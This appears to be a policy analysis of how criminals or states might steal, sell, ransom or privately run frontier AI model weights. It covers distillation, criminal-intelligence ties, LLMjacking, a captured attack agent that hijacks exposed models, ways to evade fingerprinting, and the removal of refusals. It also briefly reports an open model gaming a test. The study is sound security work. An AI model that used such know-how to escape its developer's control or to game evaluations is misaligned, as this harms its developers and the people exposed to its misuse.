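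Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems are a reason not to rely on every entry, but they don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also made based on their own records.

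Moonshot declined to comment on the US accusations, and AFP could not immediately reach StepFun, according to the AFP report *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* in The Straits Times. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP, according to its report *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Moonshot had previously denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the architecture. In July, before the agencies published their advisory, researchers had also pointed to a lack of evidence, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

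National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* summarises the ministry's position that the accusations have no basis in evidence or law, that companies everywhere use distillation, and that American developers have used it on Chinese models.

Distillation carries less legal risk than buying stolen weights. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, states that distillation is not illegal, though it can break a developer's terms of use and American officials say some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. A company that distils Claude risks losing its accounts and perhaps being sanctioned. Buying Claude's weights from a gang would much more clearly be a crime in the United States.

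Distillation is also cheap. The Insider reports Anthropic's estimate that three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, they would have cost about $480,000 in total, or about 0.5% of Banerjee's $100 million. Training on the answers costs extra, but a company that bought weights would have to pay for hardware too.

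Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to the Reuters investigation, and developers are making it harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the agencies' advice to give suspected distillers shallower reasoning or quietly switch them to a weaker model. A rival with a copy of the weights would avoid both the limits of distillation and these countermeasures.

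### A rival beyond the reach of American courts

Chinese developers have less reason to fear American courts than Pepsi did, and since November they have had more to gain from buying stolen weights. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a rule in effect since 19 November restricts overseas data centres from providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that this would mainly hurt pretraining, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities. He expected limits on distillation to hurt post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks.

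Stolen weights contain the results of both stages. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A stolen model could fill such a gap.

The table applies the formula to three kinds of buyer, using invented figures. Each buyer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the copy is genuine.

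| Buyer | Value of a genuine copy (G) | Cost of exposure (D) | Chance of exposure (e) | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American developer | $300 million | $5 billion | 10% | Nothing |
| Struggling American start-up | $100 million | $500 million | 10% | $30 million |
| Developer outside American jurisdiction | $300 million | $500 million | 20% | $140 million |

The start-up has less to lose than the leading developer, but it may not have $30 million or the hardware to run the model. The foreign developer can pay the most. But if a free model of nearly the same quality cut the value of its copy to $100 million, it should pay nothing either.

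Exposure would still hurt the foreign developer, because it probably has customers, investors or suppliers abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that companies whose distillation amounted to theft could face sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. The government may not carry out such threats. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with China. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the list for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A theft of weights would be easier to condemn than distillation, but the punishment might again depend on diplomacy.

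Several of the most likely buyers publish their models. If Moonshot or DeepSeek released a stolen model as its own, Anthropic or OpenAI could download it and compare its weights with their own. The buyer could keep the stolen model closed, though that might look suspicious. It could also train one of its own models on the stolen model's answers and publish that. But this would require a pretrained model of its own, so the stolen weights would save it much less computing power.

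Running the model would also take scarce chips. The Insider reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new users a few days after Kimi K3's launch because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Huawei's chips could ease the shortage, but engineers would have to adapt a model built for other hardware without help from the model's designers.

Finding a buyer may be the gang's biggest difficulty. A Chinese executive who received an offer like Dimson's would have to consider whether the seller was a fraud or an American agent. He might also expect his government to obtain the model for him. If the gang in the earlier example had a 5 percent chance of finding a rival willing to pay, it would have to charge $320 million for a planned theft to match ordinary extortion. That is more than twice what even the foreign developer in the table should pay. A gang that found the weights by accident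 would have to charge only about $2.7 million.

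## Selling or passing stolen weights to a state

A state could use a stolen frontier model without worrying about customers, shareholders or, for the most part, American courts. The risk of exposure makes stolen weights nearly worthless to a large American company, but it would deter a state much less. No public case involves criminals passing model weights to a government. But Russian and Chinese agencies have worked with criminals and commercial hackers for years, and American and British investigators have described several of these arrangements in detail.

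The arrangements differ in what the criminal gets out of them:

- In a sale, he already has something and offers it to an intelligence service for a price.
- When a service hires him, it pays him to obtain something in particular.
- Under protection, the service keeps the police away from him and he does it favours.
- In a seizure, the service takes what he has and pays nothing.

*Holding cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, uses the term "cyber proxy" for a wide variety of actors, including units that Russian intelligence services formally task, criminal groups that the state tolerates, and commercial enterprises. The broad term is useful for discussing a state's responsibility, but the type of arrangement would matter a great deal to a gang with stolen weights. If the gang depends on an intelligence service for its freedom, it may have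 to hand over the weights for nothing rather than sell them at a price it chooses.

### Offering stolen goods to a service

i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government agencies, provides the most detailed evidence about sales. American prosecutors charged eight of its staff and two police officers in an indictment that they made public in March 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, i-Soon charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more if the customer wanted the contents analysed. Its main customers were the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It worked with at least 43 of their bureaus and took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021.

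Sometimes a bureau ordered a particular break-in, and sometimes i-Soon's staff broke in first and then looked for a buyer, as a gang with stolen weights would have to. In 2022 they stole emails from the New York State Assembly and offered them to several branches of the Ministry of State Security. The sample they provided was a message to an assembly representative from members of a religious organisation that China bans. They also offered the ministries access to inboxes at a large American religious organisation, and at least one agency expressed interest and gave further directions.

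In late 2022 Chen Cheng, i-Soon's former chief operating officer, tried and failed to sell the Ministry of State Security access to inboxes at South Korea's foreign ministry. An associate had broken into them earlier and supplied samples, but the associate never regained access. A thief with a complete copy of a model would not have this problem, because the developer can't lock him out of it.

The defendants have not stood trial, and prosecutors don't always say whether a sale went through. i-Soon was also a contractor, not an extortion group. It employed a sales director and had dealt for years with the bureaus it approached, so it could offer them stolen emails without first convincing them that it was a genuine seller.

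Cameron Wagenius, a US Army soldier, had no such connections. He was one of three hackers who extorted dozens of companies, and he posted the supposed call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris after AT&T had reportedly paid for the deletion of its data. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that prosecutors accused him of privately demanding $500,000 from a victim that appears to be AT&T. In November 2024 he also spent more than two weeks emailing what he believed was a foreign military intelligence service, trying to sell it stolen information. Days after the exchange apparently ended, he searched Google for "can hacking be treason".

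Prosecutors did not name the country or give a price in the public filing. Nothing public shows that Wagenius sold anything to a state, or even that a foreign officer was reading his messages. He and his partners had more success selling to other criminals. According to The Record, they often offered data for thousands of dollars, and prosecutors said some of it sold. In September 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity, a court sentenced Wagenius to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $300,000 in restitution.

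Wagenius is the clearest example of an extortionist who tried to sell to a state, and he did so during the same period he was threatening the victim. A developer negotiating over stolen weights would therefore have to consider that the thief might already have offered them to a government.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Peter Williams was an insider who did get paid. He became general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. Over three years he stole eight components of exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker.

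Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes the terms of Williams's sales, which court documents set out in unusual detail. Williams used the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each tool. The first, in 2022, was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. One in December 2023 was for $2 million, and one in June 2025 was for $500,000, split into payments of $300,000, $100,000 and $100,000. The broker generally paid only after confirming that the code worked, and it owed him more if the code kept working. He also agreed to provide support for $10,000 a month.

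The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, and court documents confirm upfront payments of at least $1.3 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million and assets including a house, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million in restitution.

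Operation Zero is a private company, but it advertises that its customers include the Russian government. Williams' lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker would resell the tools to any government. If that is true, a thief could supply a state without dealing with one. A broker would also find the thief a buyer, which TeamPCP apparently had trouble doing for its stolen code.

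Operation Zero passed on tools it had bought from Williams. He recognised code he had written and sold to the Russian company in use by a South Korean broker, and he still then sold the company at least one more tool. A state that bought weights through such a company might find that other customers had them too, and the developer might also find this out.

Williams carried the tools out on a portable hard drive from a network with no internet connection, the strictest kind of isolation Anthropic has considered for model weights. An extortion group couldn't download a terabyte of weights remotely from such a network, so it would have to recruit a trusted manager like Williams to carry them out.

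### Hire and protection in the Yahoo and Evil Corp cases

In 2014 hackers broke into Yahoo and stole data on 500 million accounts. In 2017 the United States charged two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, over the breach. According to court documents quoted by GBH (2017), the officers "protected, directed, facilitated and paid" two criminal hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov. Both officers worked in the FSB unit that served as the FBI's point of contact in Moscow.

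Baratov ran an illegal business hacking email accounts for anyone who paid, and reportedly charged about $100 an account. When he pleaded guilty, he admitted that Dokuchaev had asked him to hack at least 80 accounts, at least 50 of them at Google, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Dmitry Dokuchaev, et al*. Baratov chose neither the targets nor what to do with the contents, so the case is a poor guide to what he could have charged for something valuable he had found himself.

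Belan depended more on the officers' protection. According to Dark Reading's *DOJ Charges Russian Agents in Yahoo Breach*, the FBI put him on its list of most wanted cybercriminals in 2013, and police in Europe arrested him that year, but he escaped before they could extradite him. Prosecutors alleged that the FSB officers used him instead of arresting him, and that he also exploited Yahoo's data for his own profit. In effect, part of his reward was permission to keep stealing. Neither Belan nor Baratov worked as an extortionist in this case.

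Evil Corp, a Russian group, began by stealing from bank accounts and later turned to extortion with ransomware. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence services had tasked the group before 2019 with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO members. The group's leader, Maksim Yakubets, is the son-in-law of Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB official. According to Computer Weekly, Benderskiy used his influence in Moscow to help the group after the United States charged Yakubets in December 2019.

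The National Crime Agency considered Evil Corp's relationship with the Russian intelligence services closer than the usual one of protection and payoffs. The Record compares it with the Yahoo case and with that of Vitaly Kovalev, a senior member of the Trickbot gang whom the American and British governments linked to Russian intelligence. So a major extortion group can have direct contact with an intelligence service that might want a frontier model. The agency described tasks that the services gave Evil Corp, but it did not describe the group handing over data it had stolen for ransom, which would be the closest precedent for passing on weights.

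### Taking what a criminal already has

A state security service doesn't have to negotiate with criminals on its own territory, because it can seize their computers. In January 2022 Russia's FSB raided the homes of 14 suspected members of the ransomware group REvil and seized computers and other assets. It said that it had acted on a request from the United States. The FSB would not have needed to pay for any files on those computers that REvil had stolen from its victims, though there is no public evidence that it used such files.

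Intelligence services can also secretly take what criminals have. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that a Russian espionage group, which American authorities link to the FSB, had used a criminal network of infected computers to reach Ukrainian military devices. Microsoft could not tell whether the group had rented access to the network or broken into the criminals' control panels.

A gang that stores a frontier model on a rented server would be vulnerable in the same way. If an intelligence service learned about the copy, it could break into the server and take the files while the gang was waiting for offers. An auction on a criminal forum, the method TeamPCP chose for GitHub's code, would make this more likely because it would reveal that the gang had the model.

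### What the known prices are worth as evidence

| Who supplied it | Kind of supplier | Arrangement | What was on offer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim Baratov | Hacker for hire | Hire by an FSB officer | Access to webmail accounts | Reportedly about $100 each |
| Alexsey Belan | Criminal hacker | Protection, with some pay | Yahoo's user data | Unknown |
| Evil Corp | Extortion group | Hire and protection | Cyberattacks and espionage | Unknown |
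| i-Soon | Contractor | Hire and sale | Email inboxes | $10,000 to $75,000 each, as prosecutors allege |
| Cameron Wagenius | Extortionist | Attempted sale | Stolen information | No known price |
| Peter Williams | Insider | Sale to a broker | Eight exploit components | At least $1.3 million received, over $4 million promised |

The table lists no price for any of the extortionists. Everything known about what state agencies or their suppliers pay comes from the cases of a contractor, a hacker for hire and an insider. Each had something an ordinary gang lacks, such as a regular customer or a tool with an established market.

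Even the price of an email account varies at least a hundredfold, depending on whose account it is and who is buying. Baratov sold access to webmail accounts to anyone, while i-Soon offered the inboxes of foreign ministries and dissidents to agencies that particularly wanted them. Stolen information therefore has no general price that someone could scale up to estimate the price of a model.

The $100 million that Banerjee imagined a state paying for weights would buy more than 1,300 inboxes from i-Soon at $75,000 each. i-Soon's executives expected to earn about $75 million a year by 2025 from all their customers. A local bureau could hardly approve a purchase larger than that, so a gang would have to reach someone much more senior.

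There is no known price that a state has paid for stolen phone records. AT&T reportedly paid about $370,000 to have its records deleted, and Wagenius later demanded $500,000. Both figures reflect what the owner might pay to protect itself. A foreign intelligence service would want the records to learn who had been talking to whom, and might have paid more or nothing.

Exploits are the closest comparison to stolen weights because the buyer gets a working tool. Operation Zero had also advertised payments of $200,000 to $20 million for some attacks on mobile phones, so a single item could conceivably sell for $10 million or more in this market. But these were only advertised prices, and Williams' largest contract was for a tenth of the maximum, even though he had some of the best exploits available.

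Exploits also have an established market in which brokers publish price lists and compete for sellers, so Williams could check an offer against the broker's own advertisements. Someone selling a stolen frontier model would have no such market to judge an offer by. An exploit may also be the only way into a particular phone, whereas a government without the stolen model can use another that is nearly as good. But a software update can make an exploit useless overnight, while the model would keep working.

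Williams' case is also a reason not to price weights by what they cost the developer. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, but the payments confirmed in court documents come to less than 4 percent of that.

All these prices come from dealings that investigators uncovered. If a government had secretly paid a gang $100 million, the payment would not appear in the table. The known prices therefore don't rule out a very large payment for weights, but they give no reason to expect one.

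### Why a state might buy

If a government with an ambitious AI programme obtained a frontier model, its engineers could study and build on it, its intelligence service could use it to find software flaws, and its companies could train their own models on the model's answers. The intelligence service would not need paying customers to justify the purchase, and could run the model for a few hundred analysts on a modest number of chips.

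China's government may have more reason to buy stolen weights now that the American restrictions on overseas computing have taken effect, even though Chinese companies can still use distillation. An intelligence service might be most interested in an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, because nobody outside the developer could use it or would know exactly what to defend against.

A government that gets stolen weights through criminals can also blame them for the theft. American prosecutors allege that China's security ministries used private companies and contractors to hide their involvement in hacking. If a gang with a history of extortion stole the weights, the developer and the police would probably suspect extortion before they suspected a foreign government.

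Speed is another reason. Suppose a state can attempt the theft itself for $10 million, RAND's maximum for a standard operation by a leading service, and each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success. It would spend an average of $40 million per copy. On cost alone, it should pay a gang no more than that, even for a copy it had tested. But RAND allows up to a year for such an operation, and three in four would fail. A state that wanted the model while it was still ahead might pay a good deal more for a copy that already existed.

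### Why it might not

The same calculation limits what a gang can charge. If each attempt costs a state $10 million, paying a gang $100 million saves money only if the state's own attempts would succeed less than 10 percent of the time. Anthropic admits it can't yet stop the most capable states, so the states most able to pay for weights are probably also most able to steal them. A smaller country might need the gang more, but it would have less money and computing power.

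A government would have the same reasons as a rival company to distrust the seller, and would also have to worry about malicious code in the files. Operation Zero protected itself by testing before it paid, but a gang that hands over a complete model for testing has nothing left to bargain with. Williams could offer to keep his tools working after a software update, but weights need no such support.

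The seller has just as much reason to be afraid. In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer, wrote to a foreign government offering secrets about nuclear submarines. That government gave his letter to the FBI, whose agents posed as buyers, paid him about $100,000 in cryptocurrency and arrested him. Wagenius could not be sure who was reading his emails either. The FBI is less likely to learn of an approach to Russia or China than of one to a friendly country, but American agents can pose as Russian or Chinese officers.

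Buying from criminals also gives a state only limited deniability. Williams confessed, Baratov pleaded guilty, and investigators recovered Wagenius' searches. A gang member facing decades in prison can offer prosecutors the name of the government that bought the model, and they would be very keen to have it after such a serious theft. An intelligence service may therefore trust its own officers more.

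Finally, a state might wait for a better model, unless the stolen one has a dangerous ability that its developer never intends to release.

On balance, stealing weights to sell to a state would be a poor bet for a gang. If a willing state were as hard to find as a willing rival, the gang would again have to charge $320 million for a planned theft. That is eight times the $40 million the state would spend to steal the weights itself.

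### A protected gang that finds weights by accident

A handover of weights seems most plausible when a Russian extortion group with an arrangement like Evil Corp's finds a frontier model in somebody's cloud storage. The group has already broken in, and it doesn't have to look for a buyer or worry that the officer it calls works for the FBI. Its contacts can tell people who would know what the files are.

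The gang may not earn much this way, though. The service knows who the members are and where they live, so they can hardly threaten to sell elsewhere. Suppose the gang expects to earn $20 million over the next few years if the service leaves it alone, and hiding the weights would raise the chance of losing that income by 20 percentage points. Hiding them would then cost $4 million on average, twice what the gang could expect from a 20 percent chance of a $10 million ransom. With these invented figures, the gang would do better to hand over the model, even for nothing.

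A ransom would also be hard to keep secret. The developer would probably call the FBI, and news of the theft would eventually reach Moscow. If the service wanted to use the model secretly, it might forbid the gang to contact the developer. If it did not care about secrecy, the gang could give it one copy and demand a ransom for the other, but the developer would then be paying the gang to withhold weights it had already shared.

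Russia could benefit from the model even though it has less computing power than the United States or China. An intelligence service could easily find the dozen or so chips needed to hold a terabyte of weights. Those chips would be enough for a small team to look for software flaws or sort through intercepted messages, though not to offer the model to the public.

The groups that have reached AI companies don't appear to have such protection, which weakens this scenario. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, and Jordan reportedly detained a leading suspect in the ShinyHunters case. Gangs like Evil Corp have the contacts, but no such gang committed any of the thefts from AI companies described so far.

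A hacker without state protection might offer stolen weights in exchange for it. While he was extorting AT&T, Wagenius searched for countries that would not extradite him and for information about defecting to Russia. John Binns, whom prosecutors describe as a co-conspirator, visited the Russian embassy in Turkey before his arrest to ask about citizenship, according to KrebsOnSecurity's sources. A frontier model would be much more valuable to a host government than stolen phone records. For someone already facing a long sentence, safety from extradition could be worth more than any price he could realistically negotiate.

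An intelligence service could also hire a gang to attack a developer and give the gang exploits or money. That would be a state operation using criminals, so Anthropic's promise to stop criminals would not cover it.

### What officials and threat researchers have reported about AI

Recent government accounts contain a good deal about links between criminals and intelligence services but very little about AI. When the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero in February 2026, it also sanctioned Oleg Kucherov, an alleged member of Trickbot. The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools* reports that the broker sought ties with foreign intelligence agencies and let its customers use its exploits for ransomware. It also reports that Kucherov previously had a work relationship with the broker, on which the Treasury did not elaborate. That relationship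 suggests how an extortion group might find a buyer with government customers, though it doesn't show that Trickbot sold the broker stolen data.

The Treasury also said that Operation Zero had pursued ways to extract data from AI applications, according to Dallas Express' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Russian Broker For Theft Of Government Cyber Tools* (2026). That means the information people type or upload into them, which a spy could want for the same reasons as the contents of an email inbox. The Treasury's account did not mention the weights of the models behind those applications.

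The European Union sanctioned two companies, Media Land and ML.Cloud, which it accused of leasing servers to ransomware and phishing groups. At the same time, it took measures against an FSB unit that it blames for a decade of sabotage. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reports that Yvette Cooper, Britain's foreign secretary, condemned the operations as a merger of state intelligence and criminal networks. Sharing suppliers with criminals could make it easier for an intelligence service to find out what they have stolen, but it isn't evidence that the criminals pass stolen material to the service.

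The most relevant report comes from Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek's one-sentence summary, criminal groups increasingly target AI vendors' own infrastructure, "including to steal a pre-release Claude model". If those criminals were after the weights, this would be the first public report of criminals trying to take a frontier developer's model. But "steal" could also mean using a running model without authorisation, as in the Mythos Preview case. The summary does not establish that anyone succeeded, and it mentions no state.

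## What a criminal group gains from a stolen model when open models exist

A gang that stole a model could also keep it and use it to find software flaws, write malware or sort through stolen files, which would require neither a buyer nor a ransom. But criminals already do all of this with models they haven't stolen, so the value of the weights to the gang depends on how much more it would earn with the stolen model than with the best alternative available to it.

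| Option | Ability | Refusals | Who can cut the gang off | Who pays for the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account | The best models on public sale | In place | The developer | The gang |
| Stolen access | The same, and occasionally a restricted model | In place | The developer or the account's owner | The victim |
| Open-weight model, run privately | Some months behind | Removable | The hosting company | The gang |
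| Stolen weights, run privately | The frontier, including restricted and unreleased models | Removable | The hosting company | The gang |

A criminal group can already run an open model privately, so the only advantage of stolen weights over an open model is greater ability. The group can also get most of that ability through a paid or stolen account, though without the privacy and freedom from refusals that the weights would provide. Stealing weights for its own use therefore makes sense mainly for a gang that needs a more capable model than the open ones and needs to run it privately and without refusals.

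### How far open models lag behind

Several organisations measure how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. AISI, a British government body, gives its estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), has assessed several Chinese models. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* summarises a study by the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The GLM models in the table come from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

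| Who measured | When | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
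| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Positive Technologies | December 2026 | Cyber tasks | 5 to 13 months |

The two figures for GLM-5.2 alone are the time between its release and the release of the closed model CAISI judged similar, which was GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. By this measure, GLM-5.2 is two months closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than it is overall.

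The gap between open and closed models also depends on the length of the task. AISI gave the models 70 short exercises, each testing one skill, and a simulated network of about 20 company machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on the exercises, but on the network it only got as far as one nearly seven months old. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

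A later test of long attacks found a similar lag. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was the firm's best result for an open model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model about eight months older.

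The choice of benchmark can shift the estimated gap by months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers train towards tests they can see. Doubling Epoch's four months would give eight, the same as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the post warns that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original and so make the gap look larger than it is.

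Positive Technologies' range is the widest, probably because it covers easy and hard tasks together. Most other estimates of the lag in cyber ability fall between four and seven months. One of these, from a study reported in the newsletter *Import AI 452*, estimated that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

All of these figures measure a delay, which is different from how much better the best closed model is today. In Epoch AI's index of overall ability, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 when it came out in April 2026, close to the 153 or so that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored about 159. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction with a different index. Both measures matter to a thief because the difference in scores suggests how much better a stolen model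 would be than open ones, and the delay suggests how long it would stay better.

The delay also starts when the developer releases the model, even if a gang steals it later. If open models trail by six months and a gang steals a model two months after its release, the gang could download an equally good open model about four months later.

### What criminals use now

Most criminals seem content with ordinary closed models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes chat histories that Cisco's research group Talos recovered after hackers accidentally left them exposed online. The hackers ranged from beginners to experts, and mostly used closed products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, even though they could have avoided the developers' monitoring by downloading an open model. People who leave their logs in public are presumably more careless than average,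 so others may well use open models in private.

An ordinary AI product can be enough for a serious attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected profit-driven attacker built a team of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

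Criminals who don't want to pay for a model can use somebody else's access, which is called LLMjacking. The Google and Mandiant researchers who studied Jet Night, the service that resells access for about $60 a month, found that LLMjacking had cost some victims more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total. In several cases, the intruders used stolen keys to turn on AI services that the victim had switched off, Help Net Security reports. The researchers expect criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, the use of hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, because they can resell access quickly while the victim pays.

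Google found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Sina's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). Some sellers guarantee the access and supply new login details free if the developer bans the first account. A ban therefore interrupts their customers for perhaps a few hours, which makes a model they can't be banned from using somewhat less attractive.

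Others skip the market and look for models that companies have left open to the internet. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open models. In summer 2026 the security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and captured the full instructions of an attack agent that connected to it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* explains that the agent was instructed to use whatever model it found to plan break-ins, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's owner would pay for the computing and be the first to face any ban or investigation.

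The decoy wasn't a real model, so the agent did no harm through it, and one captured set of instructions isn't enough to judge how well the method works. But the agent's operators evidently thought an average company's model was good enough. A gang that plans to mine cryptocurrency on badly protected servers would gain little from having the best hacking model.

Some sellers also market "hacker AI" as a specialised product without restrictions. Such services cost $60 to $700, according to Kommersant. Positive Technologies examined the leaked source code of one and found an ordinary open Mistral model with instructions to present itself as an AI without limits. The service mostly repeated public security articles, and the advertised functions for scanning networks and producing viruses that change their own code did not exist.

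More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 paid. If each paid once, at a price between $60 and $700, the service took in $12,000 to $140,000. That is decent money for falsely advertising a free model. The sales also suggest that customers find it hard to tell a good model from a bad one before they pay, so a seller with a real stolen frontier model would have to compete with fraudsters who make the same claims and have almost no costs.

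### The cost of running a terabyte

Running a stolen model requires hardware. Suppose its weights take up one terabyte. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need at least eight chips, which hold 1,128 gigabytes in total. The remaining 128 gigabytes have to cover working memory, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of people using the model at once.

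Rents for such chips vary a lot between providers, so the table uses three assumed prices. It compares them with Jet Night's $60 a month and with $6 a month, the price of a $200 subscription at a 97 percent discount.

| Assumed rent per chip per hour | Eight chips for a month | Customers needed at $60 | Customers needed at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $11,680 | 195 | 1,947 |
| $4 | $23,360 | 390 | 3,894 |
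| $8 | $46,720 | 779 | 7,787 |

The fake hacker AI's 200 paying users, at $60 a month each, would just cover the cheapest rent. Eight chips may not be able to serve 390 people who were promised unlimited use. The Jet Night supplier described earlier made over 17 calls a second, which would probably overwhelm a single machine.

One attempt on AISI's simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A gang that ran a model for its own work on its own machine, at $23,360 a month, would have to make about 275 such attempts a month before the machine became cheaper than paying for Claude. It would have to make about 500 for the machine to be cheaper than GLM-5.2, and nearly 20,000 for DeepSeek. These calculations use the developers' advertised prices, and actual costs may differ.

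A gang can spend less by renting chips only when it needs the model. Eight chips at $4 an hour each cost about $5,400 a week. Running an open model privately also requires paying for hardware, and Kimi K3 is larger than the terabyte assumed here. Hardware costs are therefore a reason to prefer an account over a stolen model, but hardly a reason to prefer a private open model over a stolen one.

Instead of renting servers, some criminal and state-backed groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there, Sina reports. A frontier model is harder to hide this way than a small one, because the gang needs eight connected high-memory chips whose owner won't notice they are being used. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, pointed out that many companies are still working out how much AI they need, so a sudden jump in usage may look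 normal to them.

### Why a public service would fail

A gang could try to cover these costs by selling access to the stolen model, but competitors that sell access through stolen keys would pay much less to provide it. Google's researchers believe one such competitor, Jet Night, can make a profit only because its keys are stolen. A gang running the model on its own chips would have to match Jet Night's prices while paying rent, or charge more for a model that most customers could already use through a stolen account.

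Reliability might be a selling point for a service running on stolen weights. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the theft and revoked their keys, and a service with its own copy of the weights would avoid such outages. But if it kept answering as Claude after Anthropic had closed every account it could be using, Anthropic would have good reason to suspect that somebody had the weights.

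The developer could then subscribe under a false name and test the model for a hidden fingerprint. A criminal who bypassed the fingerprint would still have a large machine running continuously in one place, a hosting company that knows who pays for it, and customers who might talk to the police. Jet Night's operators face some of these risks too, but they resell stolen keys and can move to a new server in minutes. To move a stolen model, a criminal would have to copy a terabyte of weights and find another eight chips, and he would also be wanted for a far more serious theft.

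Running a public service on the stolen model would also make it harder for the gang to extort the developer. The developer would know its model was out, so a threat to reveal the theft would be worthless, and the developer would have less reason to pay the gang to delete a copy that strangers were already using.

### Models that criminals can't buy

Stolen weights would add the most for a gang if they came from a model whose hacking abilities the developer reserves for approved users. The comparison so far has assumed that a gang can get most of what it wants elsewhere, which isn't true of these models.

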